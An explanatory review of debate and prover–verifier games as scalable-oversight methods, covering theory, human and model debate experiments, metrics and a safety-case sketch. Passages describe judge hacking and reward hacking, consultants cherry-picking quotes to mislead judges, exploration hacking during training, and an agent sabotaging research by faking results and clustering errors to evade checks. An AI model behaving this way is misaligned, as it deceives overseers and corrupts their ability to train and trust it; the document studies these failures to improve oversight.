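# Language-model debate and legibility experiments as tests of protocol assumptions

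## How debate and prover–verifier protocols work

Debate and prover–verifier games are methods for supervising an AI system with a judge weaker than the system. In debate, two AI systems argue and the judge, a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model writes solutions and a weak model scores each one for correctness. Training rewards the strong model for correct solutions that the weak model accepts. Both methods are part of what researchers call scalable oversight, the search for ways to keep supervision accurate as AI systems grow more capable.

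These protocols are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model merely learns to sound truthful. Some developers now use another model as the rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) regard having an older model grade its successor as a natural way for AI development to proceed. In that arrangement, the grader is from the start less capable than the model it grades.

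*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. In still harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out these flaws, but its criticism might be bogus and need to be exposed in turn, and so on. Debate structures this potentially endless series of criticisms as a game.

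### From interactive proofs to debate

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has had a model of this situation since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a prover with unlimited power. The verifier is honest and has to settle a yes-or-no question even though the prover may be dishonest. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, built a machine-learning game on this model and kept its two conditions. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is yes. Soundness means that no prover can trick the verifier into answering yes when the right answer is no.

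One of their toy tasks shows how a message from an untrusted party can still be useful. The verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover, which always argues that it does, learns to send the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier looks there. The prover can point to a plus if the image has one. Otherwise, it can only offer the patch that looks most like a plus, and the verifier rejects it.

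A second, opposing party helps with the many questions that no single piece of evidence can settle. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2 to the power of 100. The judge can add, subtract and test one number for primality, but could never work through the whole range. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds, they disagree over a single number, which the judge tests. Alice's only safe strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start. Bob helps the judge only if he can tell which half is wrong.

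Arguments in ordinary language do not split so neatly. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. They also proved a formal result for idealised debaters and judges.

People and language models will never be perfectly complete or sound, so *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses relaxed versions of both properties. Relaxed completeness requires the prover to be correct usually and the verifier to accept most of its correct solutions. Relaxed soundness requires the verifier to rarely accept wrong solutions from provers that have had a limited amount of optimisation towards fooling it. The limit matters because full soundness covers every possible prover and an experiment tries only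 a few, so an experiment can show that soundness fails but cannot prove that it holds.

### One question under three protocols

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes transcripts of debates between language models. The models debate questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Only the debaters can read the story, so there is an information gap between them and the judge. Debaters may quote the story, and a software tool marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. Each debate has three rounds, and each debater may write up to 150 words per round.

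One question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both candidate answers, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer they go prospecting, find no radioactivity and have lunch, while in the wrong one Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

The debaters write their openings at the same time. Debater A, defending the correct answer, quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby, then the lines in which the pair give up the search and decide to eat their sandwiches. Debater B quotes a long passage of Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive, and presents it as part of the hike. In the second round, A objects that this explanation comes later, at dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B replies that the hike was also an educational journey, and quotes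 more of Eddie on heat and chain reactions. In the third round, A repeats the order of events. B partly concedes, but complains that A dwells on timing and argues that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge chooses A with 85% confidence, noting that the isotope conversation seems to have taken place at dinner.

The mother's question mattered most, but B had no reason to reveal it and the judge had no way of knowing that it existed.

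The truthful debater can still lose by arguing badly. In another transcript, the debaters disagree over which of two characters, Paul or the narrator, said he was scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. In the story, the narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth, and Paul answers that he is researching for a meat trust. The truthful debater could have settled the dispute in a couple of lines by quoting both the question and the answer, but quoted only the answer, three times, and the judge gave the wrong answer 55%. Completeness requires the judge to accept correct answers only when they are properly argued, so it does not cover this case.

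In consultancy, the judge questions one AI system instructed to defend a single answer to the Teena question, right or wrong. If that answer is the isotope lesson, the consultant shows the judge Eddie's explanation and says that he gave it on the hike. A sharp judge might ask where the conversation happens, but the consultant still chooses which lines to show. Khan and colleagues remarked that a lone consultant could easily find convincing quotations for either answer.

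A real consultancy from the same collection followed this pattern. The question was why nobody in a town knows a man named Haron Gorka, and the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. The judge asked outright whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, which was the correct answer. The consultant kept quoting townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line about his centuries of travel between stars. The judge leaned towards the false-name answer. Questioning does sometimes work. Another judge kept pressing a consultant for evidence that a senator had scolded a character, got the consultant to admit that the claim was only an inference, and rejected it.

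Under direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. In Teena's case, that means guessing between two hikes. Michael and colleagues used questions from the same dataset and recorded their judges' beliefs before any argument. In 91% of debates, the judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Comparing debate with consultancy isolates the effect of the opponent. Khan and colleagues gave the consultant 300 words a round, the two debaters' combined total, so that the amount of text would not explain a difference in results. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert advises a person who cannot check the advice. They made the consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) conceded in *On scalable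 oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, after debate beat it in their experiments.

Comparing debate with direct answering shows whether the arguments help the judge. Direct answering is easy to beat when the debaters hold a text the judge has never seen. It is much harder to beat under a capability gap, where the judge and debaters see the same problem but the debaters reason better. A judge who can already solve many of the problems alone may be talked out of a right answer by a clever case for the wrong one. For questions about a text, researchers often also test a judge who can read it, which gives a rough ceiling on accuracy.

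### Sides, turns and rewards

In the transcripts above, the experimenters assigned the sides. This guarantees that each answer has a defender, so the judge can't treat the fact that an answer is defended as evidence for it. It also makes one model argue for an answer it may have good reason to think is false, which a developer is unlikely to want from a deployed system.

In the original game of Irving and colleagues, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues included an intermediate version, open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose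 it. Similarly, in proposer-and-critic debates, the proposer offers its own solution and the critic argues that it is wrong.

Judge accuracy has to be interpreted differently when consultants choose their side than when they are assigned one. When consultants in the 2024 study argued for the answers they preferred, those answers were correct on 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of the text-only questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always agreed would have scored the same percentages, compared with 50% when sides were assigned. High accuracy with chosen sides may therefore reflect a good consultant and a credulous judge, so it is more informative to measure how often the judge catches the consultant's mistakes.

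Debaters can speak simultaneously, so that neither sees the other's current argument until both have finished, or sequentially, so that the second speaker can reply immediately and gets the last word. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. In the 2024 experiments, turn order made no significant difference to judge accuracy, but those debaters hadn't been trained to debate and so had no practice at exploiting the last word. A proposer has to go before a critic, since the critic needs a solution to criticise. Some versions let the proposer answer the critique.

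The debates described so far help a judge answer a question. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. The debaters learn through self-play, with the judge's decision as the reward, and after training the model can answer without a debate. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer solves a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a weaker judge that stays fixed during training votes eight times. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the accompanying blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say that they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment.

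A judge that is right four times in five may be a useful adviser on any one question, but using its verdicts as a training reward could do harm if its mistakes follow a pattern that the proposer can learn.

### The prover–verifier game

In the game of Kirchner and colleagues, a helpful prover writes correct solutions and a sneaky prover writes incorrect ones, both aiming to convince a verifier. The verifier, a smaller model, learns to tell the two kinds apart. One language model plays both provers and is told which role to take. Any solution that fits the assigned role receives a higher reward than any that does not, so the sneaky prover gains nothing by writing a persuasive correct answer. Among solutions that fit, more convincing ones receive higher rewards. Training alternates between the provers and the verifier. It is meant to make the helpful prover's solutions legible, meaning that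 a reader can easily and reliably tell whether they are correct. Unlike the judge in most debates, the verifier learns during the game, and it reads one solution at a time with no opponent to comment on it. The training also needs an answer key, which for Kirchner and colleagues came with a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

### Measures, best-of-N and judge hacking

Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the true answer. Khan and colleagues measured it in debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side had the better debater. For consultancy, they averaged it over consultants defending the right answer and consultants defending the wrong one. Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. When debate is used for training, proposer accuracy measures success more directly, because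 the proposer's answer is what people will use.

Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy can diverge. Suppose a proposer solves 90 problems out of 100. A judge who accepts every answer is 90% accurate but provides no supervision. If a critic then persuades the judge to reject every answer, judge accuracy falls to 10% while proposer accuracy stays at 90%. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues in 2026 scored their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts track the truth. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, so the judge in this example would score 0 in both cases.

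Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results. They then converted win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a debater with a 400-point lead should win about ten debates out of eleven. Win rates and overall Elo ratings measure persuasiveness and can be computed without an answer key, but testing whether persuasiveness goes together with truth requires one.

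Training large models is expensive, so many experiments instead use best-of-N, in which the model writes N versions of an argument and a scoring model keeps the one it rates highest. Khan and colleagues used up to 16 versions and scored them with a model that, like the judge, had no access to the story, which imitates optimisation against the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used four versions and had the debater model pick the most persuasive. Best-of-N can only select arguments that the model already produces fairly often. Reinforcement learning can build up habits that the original model almost never showed, so a judge who stays accurate under best-of-N may still be misled by a trained debater.

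Judge hacking is winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a flawed measure without doing the intended task. Arcadia Alignment, a group that runs experiments on debate, worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. A proposer who gets wrong answers past the judge defeats soundness, while a critic who talks the judge out of correct ones defeats completeness. Kenton and colleagues saw the second kind of hacking in preliminary runs for their 2026 paper. With no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Taking more votes from the same judge would not have helped much, because repetition averages out random mistakes but not a consistent bias toward long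 critiques.

The reward goes up during training whether the proposer is getting better or only more persuasive, so it is hard to tell which is happening from the training run alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore used mathematics problems with known answers. They kept the answers out of the debate training and used them to check whether the judge's verdicts were becoming less accurate.

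## What the theory assumes and how an experiment can test it

Unlike mathematics problems, most questions worth debating have no answer key, so trust in the outcome has to rest on the rules of the game. Theorists have proved guarantees about such rules for idealised players. Anil and colleagues have one for the equilibria of prover–verifier games, and debate has two main ones. Roughly, the debate guarantees are that the right side wins if the debaters play well enough and the judge can do one small task reliably.

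### A weak judge and unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical algorithm. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a debater can provide evidence, the judge can also answer the questions in NP, a class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. For example, filling in a very large Sudoku grid may be hard, but checking a completed one is easy.

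Adding a second debater lets the judge decide still harder questions. Suppose Alice, who wants a "yes", makes a statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge computes a verdict H(q, x, y) on the question q, where 1 means "yes". Alice can force a win exactly when some x makes the verdict "yes" whatever y Bob chooses, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further exchange adds another ∃ and another ∀. The theorem covers debates in which the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. With optimal play and a suitable polynomial-time judge, these debates can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

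The proof takes two lines. Complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers that ends in an easy check, which has the form of a debate. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and the prime-counting problem from the 2018 paper.

A debate can stay short because it follows only one line of argument. Alice makes the statement she expects to hold up best, and Bob attacks where he expects her to be weakest, so the outcome reflects all the arguments they considered and passed over. The judge may not even have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) shows that it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

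Optimal play is hard to achieve. A debater who overlooks the one good reply loses a debate it should have won, and the theorem puts no limit on the computing power needed to find that reply. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their method of checking a long simulation by repeatedly halving it also fails if the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest Alice could pick the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final outcome is very improbable.

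### An honest debater with limited time

Exposing a lie may take far more work than inventing it. This does not matter if both debaters have unlimited computing power, but it matters a great deal for real systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires the honest side to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with no limit.

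Brown-Cohen and colleagues also changed the model of human judgement. Their proofs represent it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions such as whether a medical study has an obvious flaw, but whose code nobody can inspect. The classic theorems about a single prover convincing a weak verifier are false for computations that consult an oracle, so they used two competing provers instead. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) later extended efficient proofs with a single prover to some of these computations.

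Completeness requires that when the true answer is yes, the honest debater arguing for it wins with probability at least c against every possible opponent. Soundness requires that when the true answer is no, no opponent can make the judge answer "yes" with probability above s. The definition also requires c > 1/2 > s.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out her whole computation, including every point where she relied on human judgement. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation. If every step is right, any step Bob names will pass the check. For a computation of T steps, the honest side's work grows as T log T. The judge's work grows only as l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle, and the judge asks a constant number of these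 questions regardless of T.

People do not all give the same answer, so another version of the theorem allows the oracle to answer at random with fixed probabilities. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that three people in four would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, a sample of raters looks at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed grows as K², where K measures how strongly a small shift in people's answers could change the final conclusion. The guarantee is weaker than before, with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict strengthens it.

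In return, Alice must write down an argument that people could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. The theorem allows for raters who disagree with one another, but not for raters who share a mistake. The oracle's answers define what is true, so a misconception that everyone holds is treated as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some of the questions.

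### Six assumptions and what would count against them

These guarantees apply to language models that argue in English only if at least the following assumptions are true, or close to true.

1. The judge can settle the final disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to a dispute about "left adjoints". They suggested that a judge who had never met the term could still check whether the last inference followed from premises that both sides accepted. If so, judges should decide an isolated final step correctly much more often than they decide the original question. It would count against the assumption if they did no better on the isolated step, or if each new statement kept swinging their opinion right up to the end of the debate.

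2. Debaters cannot systematically exploit the judge's errors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to wash out over training and worry only about systematic ones. An experiment in the 2018 paper shows why. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, before an image classifier that saw only the six pixels they revealed. When the pixels were random, the classifier's mistakes were fairly scattered. When a liar chose half of them, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because a 5 could easily pass for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. The assumption predicts that verdicts track the truth as closely after training against the judge as before. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation during training as reward hacking, and such a fall would be evidence against it.

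3. Being right is an advantage in persuasion. If two equally skilled debaters swap sides, whichever has the correct answer should win more often, and the advantage should hold or grow as both improve. In the digit game, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, while the classifier alone was 59.4% accurate with random pixels. That was when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could keep its options open, the honest player's share fell to 74.4%. Neither player could lie about a pixel, however, and debaters who use words can lie about almost anything. An advantage that shrank as debaters became more skilful would be bad news even if judges were still mostly right.

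4. Training reaches near-optimal play. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to the first one that lies again. Buhl and colleagues suggest a check: freeze one debater and go on training its opponent. Near an equilibrium the opponent should gain very little. If it soon starts winning, or if proposer accuracy climbs and collapses in turn, training has stopped somewhere else.

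5. Hard arguments split into parts that a judge can check. If an argument is wrong, a capable opponent should be able to find a particular error that the judge will recognise. The damaging result would be an obfuscated argument, where both debaters can tell that something is wrong and neither can say where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a protocol for such cases, which accepts a correct argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its parts would not overturn it. Some knowledge may not split at all. Buhl and colleagues mention research taste, which people pick up from many examples and find hard to defend step by step.

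6. The debaters are evenly matched. Self-play gives both sides the same model but not the same job, since solving a problem and finding a flaw in a solution can differ in difficulty. Speaking order can matter too. The honest player in the digit game won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Swapping roles or turns should make little difference to how often the truth wins. One role winning nearly every debate, whoever is right, would count against the assumption, and that is what the critic did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit.

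A single bad result seldom shows which assumption has failed. If a wrong proposer beats its critic, the critic may have missed the error, or it may have found the error but failed to convince the judge. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by telling the critic where the error is and running the debate again. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did something similar by scoring the critic's assessment of each answer separately from the judge's verdict. They found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

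### From the end of training to deployment

Even if all six assumptions hold, they support a claim only about a game at equilibrium, not about a model in use. Buhl and colleagues tried to address this by sketching a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

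The argument consists of four claims. Training has brought the model close to an equilibrium of the debate game. Near that equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. That fraction stays small during deployment. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Debate theorems mainly address the claim about wrong answers, and they don't fully establish it. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks people to judge each branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with a fraction of the work, but the hypothetical process could itself be wrong. For example, if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches, people who each judged a single branch might never notice.

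The claim about training faces a different obstacle, exploration hacking. A model might deliberately avoid some strategy during training, such as a type of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training can't reinforce what the model never tries, so the reward would level off as if the model had reached equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but concede that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

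In deployment, Irving and colleagues would use the trained model's answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the second debater running and trust the answer unless it objects. Buhl and colleagues would have the company run a debate on every answer and action, and regularly retrain the model on the outcomes. A model that had only pretended to be honest in training would then face the same pressure to be honest after deployment.

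A low average error rate is not enough to make errors tolerable without further safeguards. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average run contains one error. If errors were independent, a run would almost never contain 20. But an agent that chose when to make errors could put all 20 into one run out of every 20 and keep the same average. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible. They also add a separate round of debates on the finished paper and reset the datacentre so that errors cannot build up from run to run.

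They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. Elasky and colleagues describe their experiments as a test of one narrow prerequisite: whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal for rewarding answers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. It argues that the people who write them borrow the name from safety-critical industries but pay too little attention to the purpose of safety cases there, which is to work out how to reduce hazards over a system's whole life.

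### Loss and regret

The theorems assume that debaters already know how the judge decides, but in training they have to work this out from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this learning problem over T rounds. In each round, the proposer answers a question, a responder argues against the answer, and both see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The proposer takes a loss if the judge rejects its answer, and the responder takes a loss if the judge accepts it.

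Aiming for the fewest losses in the worst case does not help the responder choose a strategy. In the worst case, the proposer is right every time and its arguments are irrefutable, so the responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. Every strategy, including never disagreeing with the proposer, is therefore equally good by this standard.

Lechner and colleagues built a small example in which this leads to many mistakes. A question has two possible answers, and the proposer can support either one with a sound argument or a weak one. Given the sound argument, the judge always returns the true answer. Given the weak one, the judge repeats whatever the responder says. Suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, it wins, has no reason to change, and is wrong in every round. A random start has a one in four chance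 of this, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. The proposer's expected number of losses is at most 1.5, so the training would look successful if judged by the proposer's rewards.

Regret corrects the responder's target by ignoring rounds that no responder could have won. To keep its regret low, the responder has to contest every answer it might be able to overturn. In the example, the responder always says the opposite of the proposer, the proposer loses unless it gives the right answer with the sound argument, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

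In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Let U be the number of rounds in which the proposer was irrefutably right. It made no mistakes in those rounds, so it made at most T − U mistakes over all T rounds. Exactly one debater loses each round, so their losses sum to T. Subtracting U from the responder's losses turns this total into the sum of their regrets, so T − U equals that sum.

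The bound is useful only if both regrets can be small. In another of the paper's examples they cannot, and opponents who minimise regret still get half the answers wrong in the worst case, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. In practice, reinforcement learning rewards a critic for beating the proposer it faces, so a critic that tried disagreeing in the tiny example would be rewarded for it. The result therefore shows that a guarantee about losses is of little use unless critics explore, not that trained critics will be lazy.

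Lechner and colleagues also studied unreliable judges. If the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, even when the debaters cooperate. This happens in the worst case, when the wrong verdicts fall where they do the most damage. A debater that exploits the judge's weaknesses would push training toward this worst case.

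### Judge accuracy and the incentive to be right

An inaccurate judge can still be useful for training. Suppose a proposer gets 80 out of 100 answers right. The table compares a judge that accepts every answer, a very strict judge, and the same strict judge after the proposer has learned to write wrong answers that the judge tends to accept.

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts incorrect answers | Accuracy | Advantage of being correct |
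|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 points |
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 43% | +25 points |
| Strict, after exploitation | 30% | 40% | 36% | −10 points |

The strict judge accepts 24 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 19 of the 20 incorrect ones, so it judges 43 of the 100 answers correctly, fewer than the 50 expected from coin flips. But a correct answer is six times as likely as an incorrect one to receive a reward (30% versus 5%).

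Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticised earlier debate experiments for relying on judge accuracy. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, one model chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who simply believed it would outscore most real protocols. They proposed measuring how much better an AI scores when arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

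*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a common training method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this model, the advantage in the last column also determines the direction of training. If the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, correct answers eventually take over, and the judge's errors only slow this down. If it accepts both equally often, training doesn't systematically favor either, and if it accepts incorrect answers more often, those take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted.

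Their equations also give the speed at which training improves the proposer. With 80% of answers correct, the strict judge pushes the proposer towards correct answers about 23% as hard as a perfect judge would. In this model, that fraction exactly equals the judge's Matthews correlation (0.23), which is a good reason to prefer that measure to accuracy. But the calculation holds only for the current error rates. In the last row of the table, the judge and the share of correct answers are the same, but the error rates are different and training makes the proposer worse.

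It is less clear whether the two kinds of error do equal harm. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse because it teaches the language model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, the errors count equally because answers compete, so failing to reward a right answer puts it at a disadvantage.

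*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of reward error on tasks scored by unit tests. The peak test score was 0.896 when the noisy reward rejected 50% of correct solutions and accepted 5% of wrong ones, 0.878 when it rejected 5% of correct solutions and accepted 50% of wrong ones, and 0.892 when both rates were 5%. For a proposer who is right 80% of the time, changing from the first pair of rates to the second would raise judge accuracy from 59% to 86%, although a correct answer is 45 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one in both cases. The stricter reward led to a slightly higher test score, but the comparison comes from runs with a single random seed.

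## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Experiments are needed to show whether real judges accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and much of the early evidence comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the dataset behind the debate about Teena's hike. It contains multiple-choice questions about English passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), written by people who had read the whole passage. Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while people with enough time got 93.5% right.

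Researchers choose hard questions for the debates and keep only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Ideally they would test whether debate can bring a non-expert to the level of a real expert, but Michael explained in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that it is difficult to design repeatable tests of this. Hiding a short story from the judge avoids this problem. Reading the story is enough to make someone an expert on it, and a judge who hasn't read it is a novice because general knowledge is almost no help with fiction.

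### What a verified quotation settles

In the debate theorems, an argument narrows until the judge has only one small step to check. In a QuALITY debate, the closest equivalent is checking whether certain words occur in the story, which a judge who trusts the quotation software can't get wrong.

Even when a quotation exactly matches the text, the judge can still be wrong about who is speaking, whether the speaker is lying, or what happens on the next page. The quotation from Teena's isotope lecture, for example, was genuine but came from the wrong scene. In the original protocol, the judge has to rule on only one component of the argument. Khan and colleagues had their judges weigh the whole transcript, and acknowledged that their protocol was looser.

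Another experiment used GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge to test how much the quotations contributed. The judge did worst when the debaters could only argue, better when they could argue and quote, and best when they could only quote. The ordering was the same in consultancy. Once this judge had the quotations, adding the debaters' arguments made it less accurate, because the arguments mostly helped whoever was defending the wrong answer.

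### Two null results

The first experiments on this task found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting snippets from the passage. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could look through the passage, some also saw the snippets, and others saw both the snippets and the arguments.

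About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best distractor. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

The writers had worked independently, so none of them had pointed out flaws in another's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second turn, in which new writers attacked the existing arguments. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time with snippets alone and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers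 changed the scoring to encourage judges to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In the first study, extracts from the story helped the judges, but people's arguments about the extracts did not. But these judges could consult the passage themselves, so they needed the debaters less, and a writer who made a false claim never had to defend it.

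### Human debaters and a judge with no story

Michael and colleagues withheld the passage from the judge, let the judge question the debaters, and let debates run until the judge chose to stop. They recruited 19 people: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. All 19 both debated and judged. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and a lone consultant had twice that.

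Judges stated a probability for each answer on every turn. Their final score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked to continue. A judge who stops after two continuations with 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, and one who stops then with 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. A judge who stops at the outset with 50% on each answer scores −1. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe and stopping once they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

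The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, some with people arguing and some with GPT-4. The judges were always human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 |
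| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 |

With human debaters, the ten-point advantage of debate over consultancy is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because consultancies began only in June and the mix of participants had changed by then. Some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys, so the researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

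Judges in consultancies saw more of the story than judges in debates (5.8% against 3.5%) but made more mistakes. Their accuracy depended on which lines they saw. The researchers illustrated this with one question that they ran in all four settings. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. The story contains an excellent quotation for the wrong answer, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side welcomes any disturbance near the United States.

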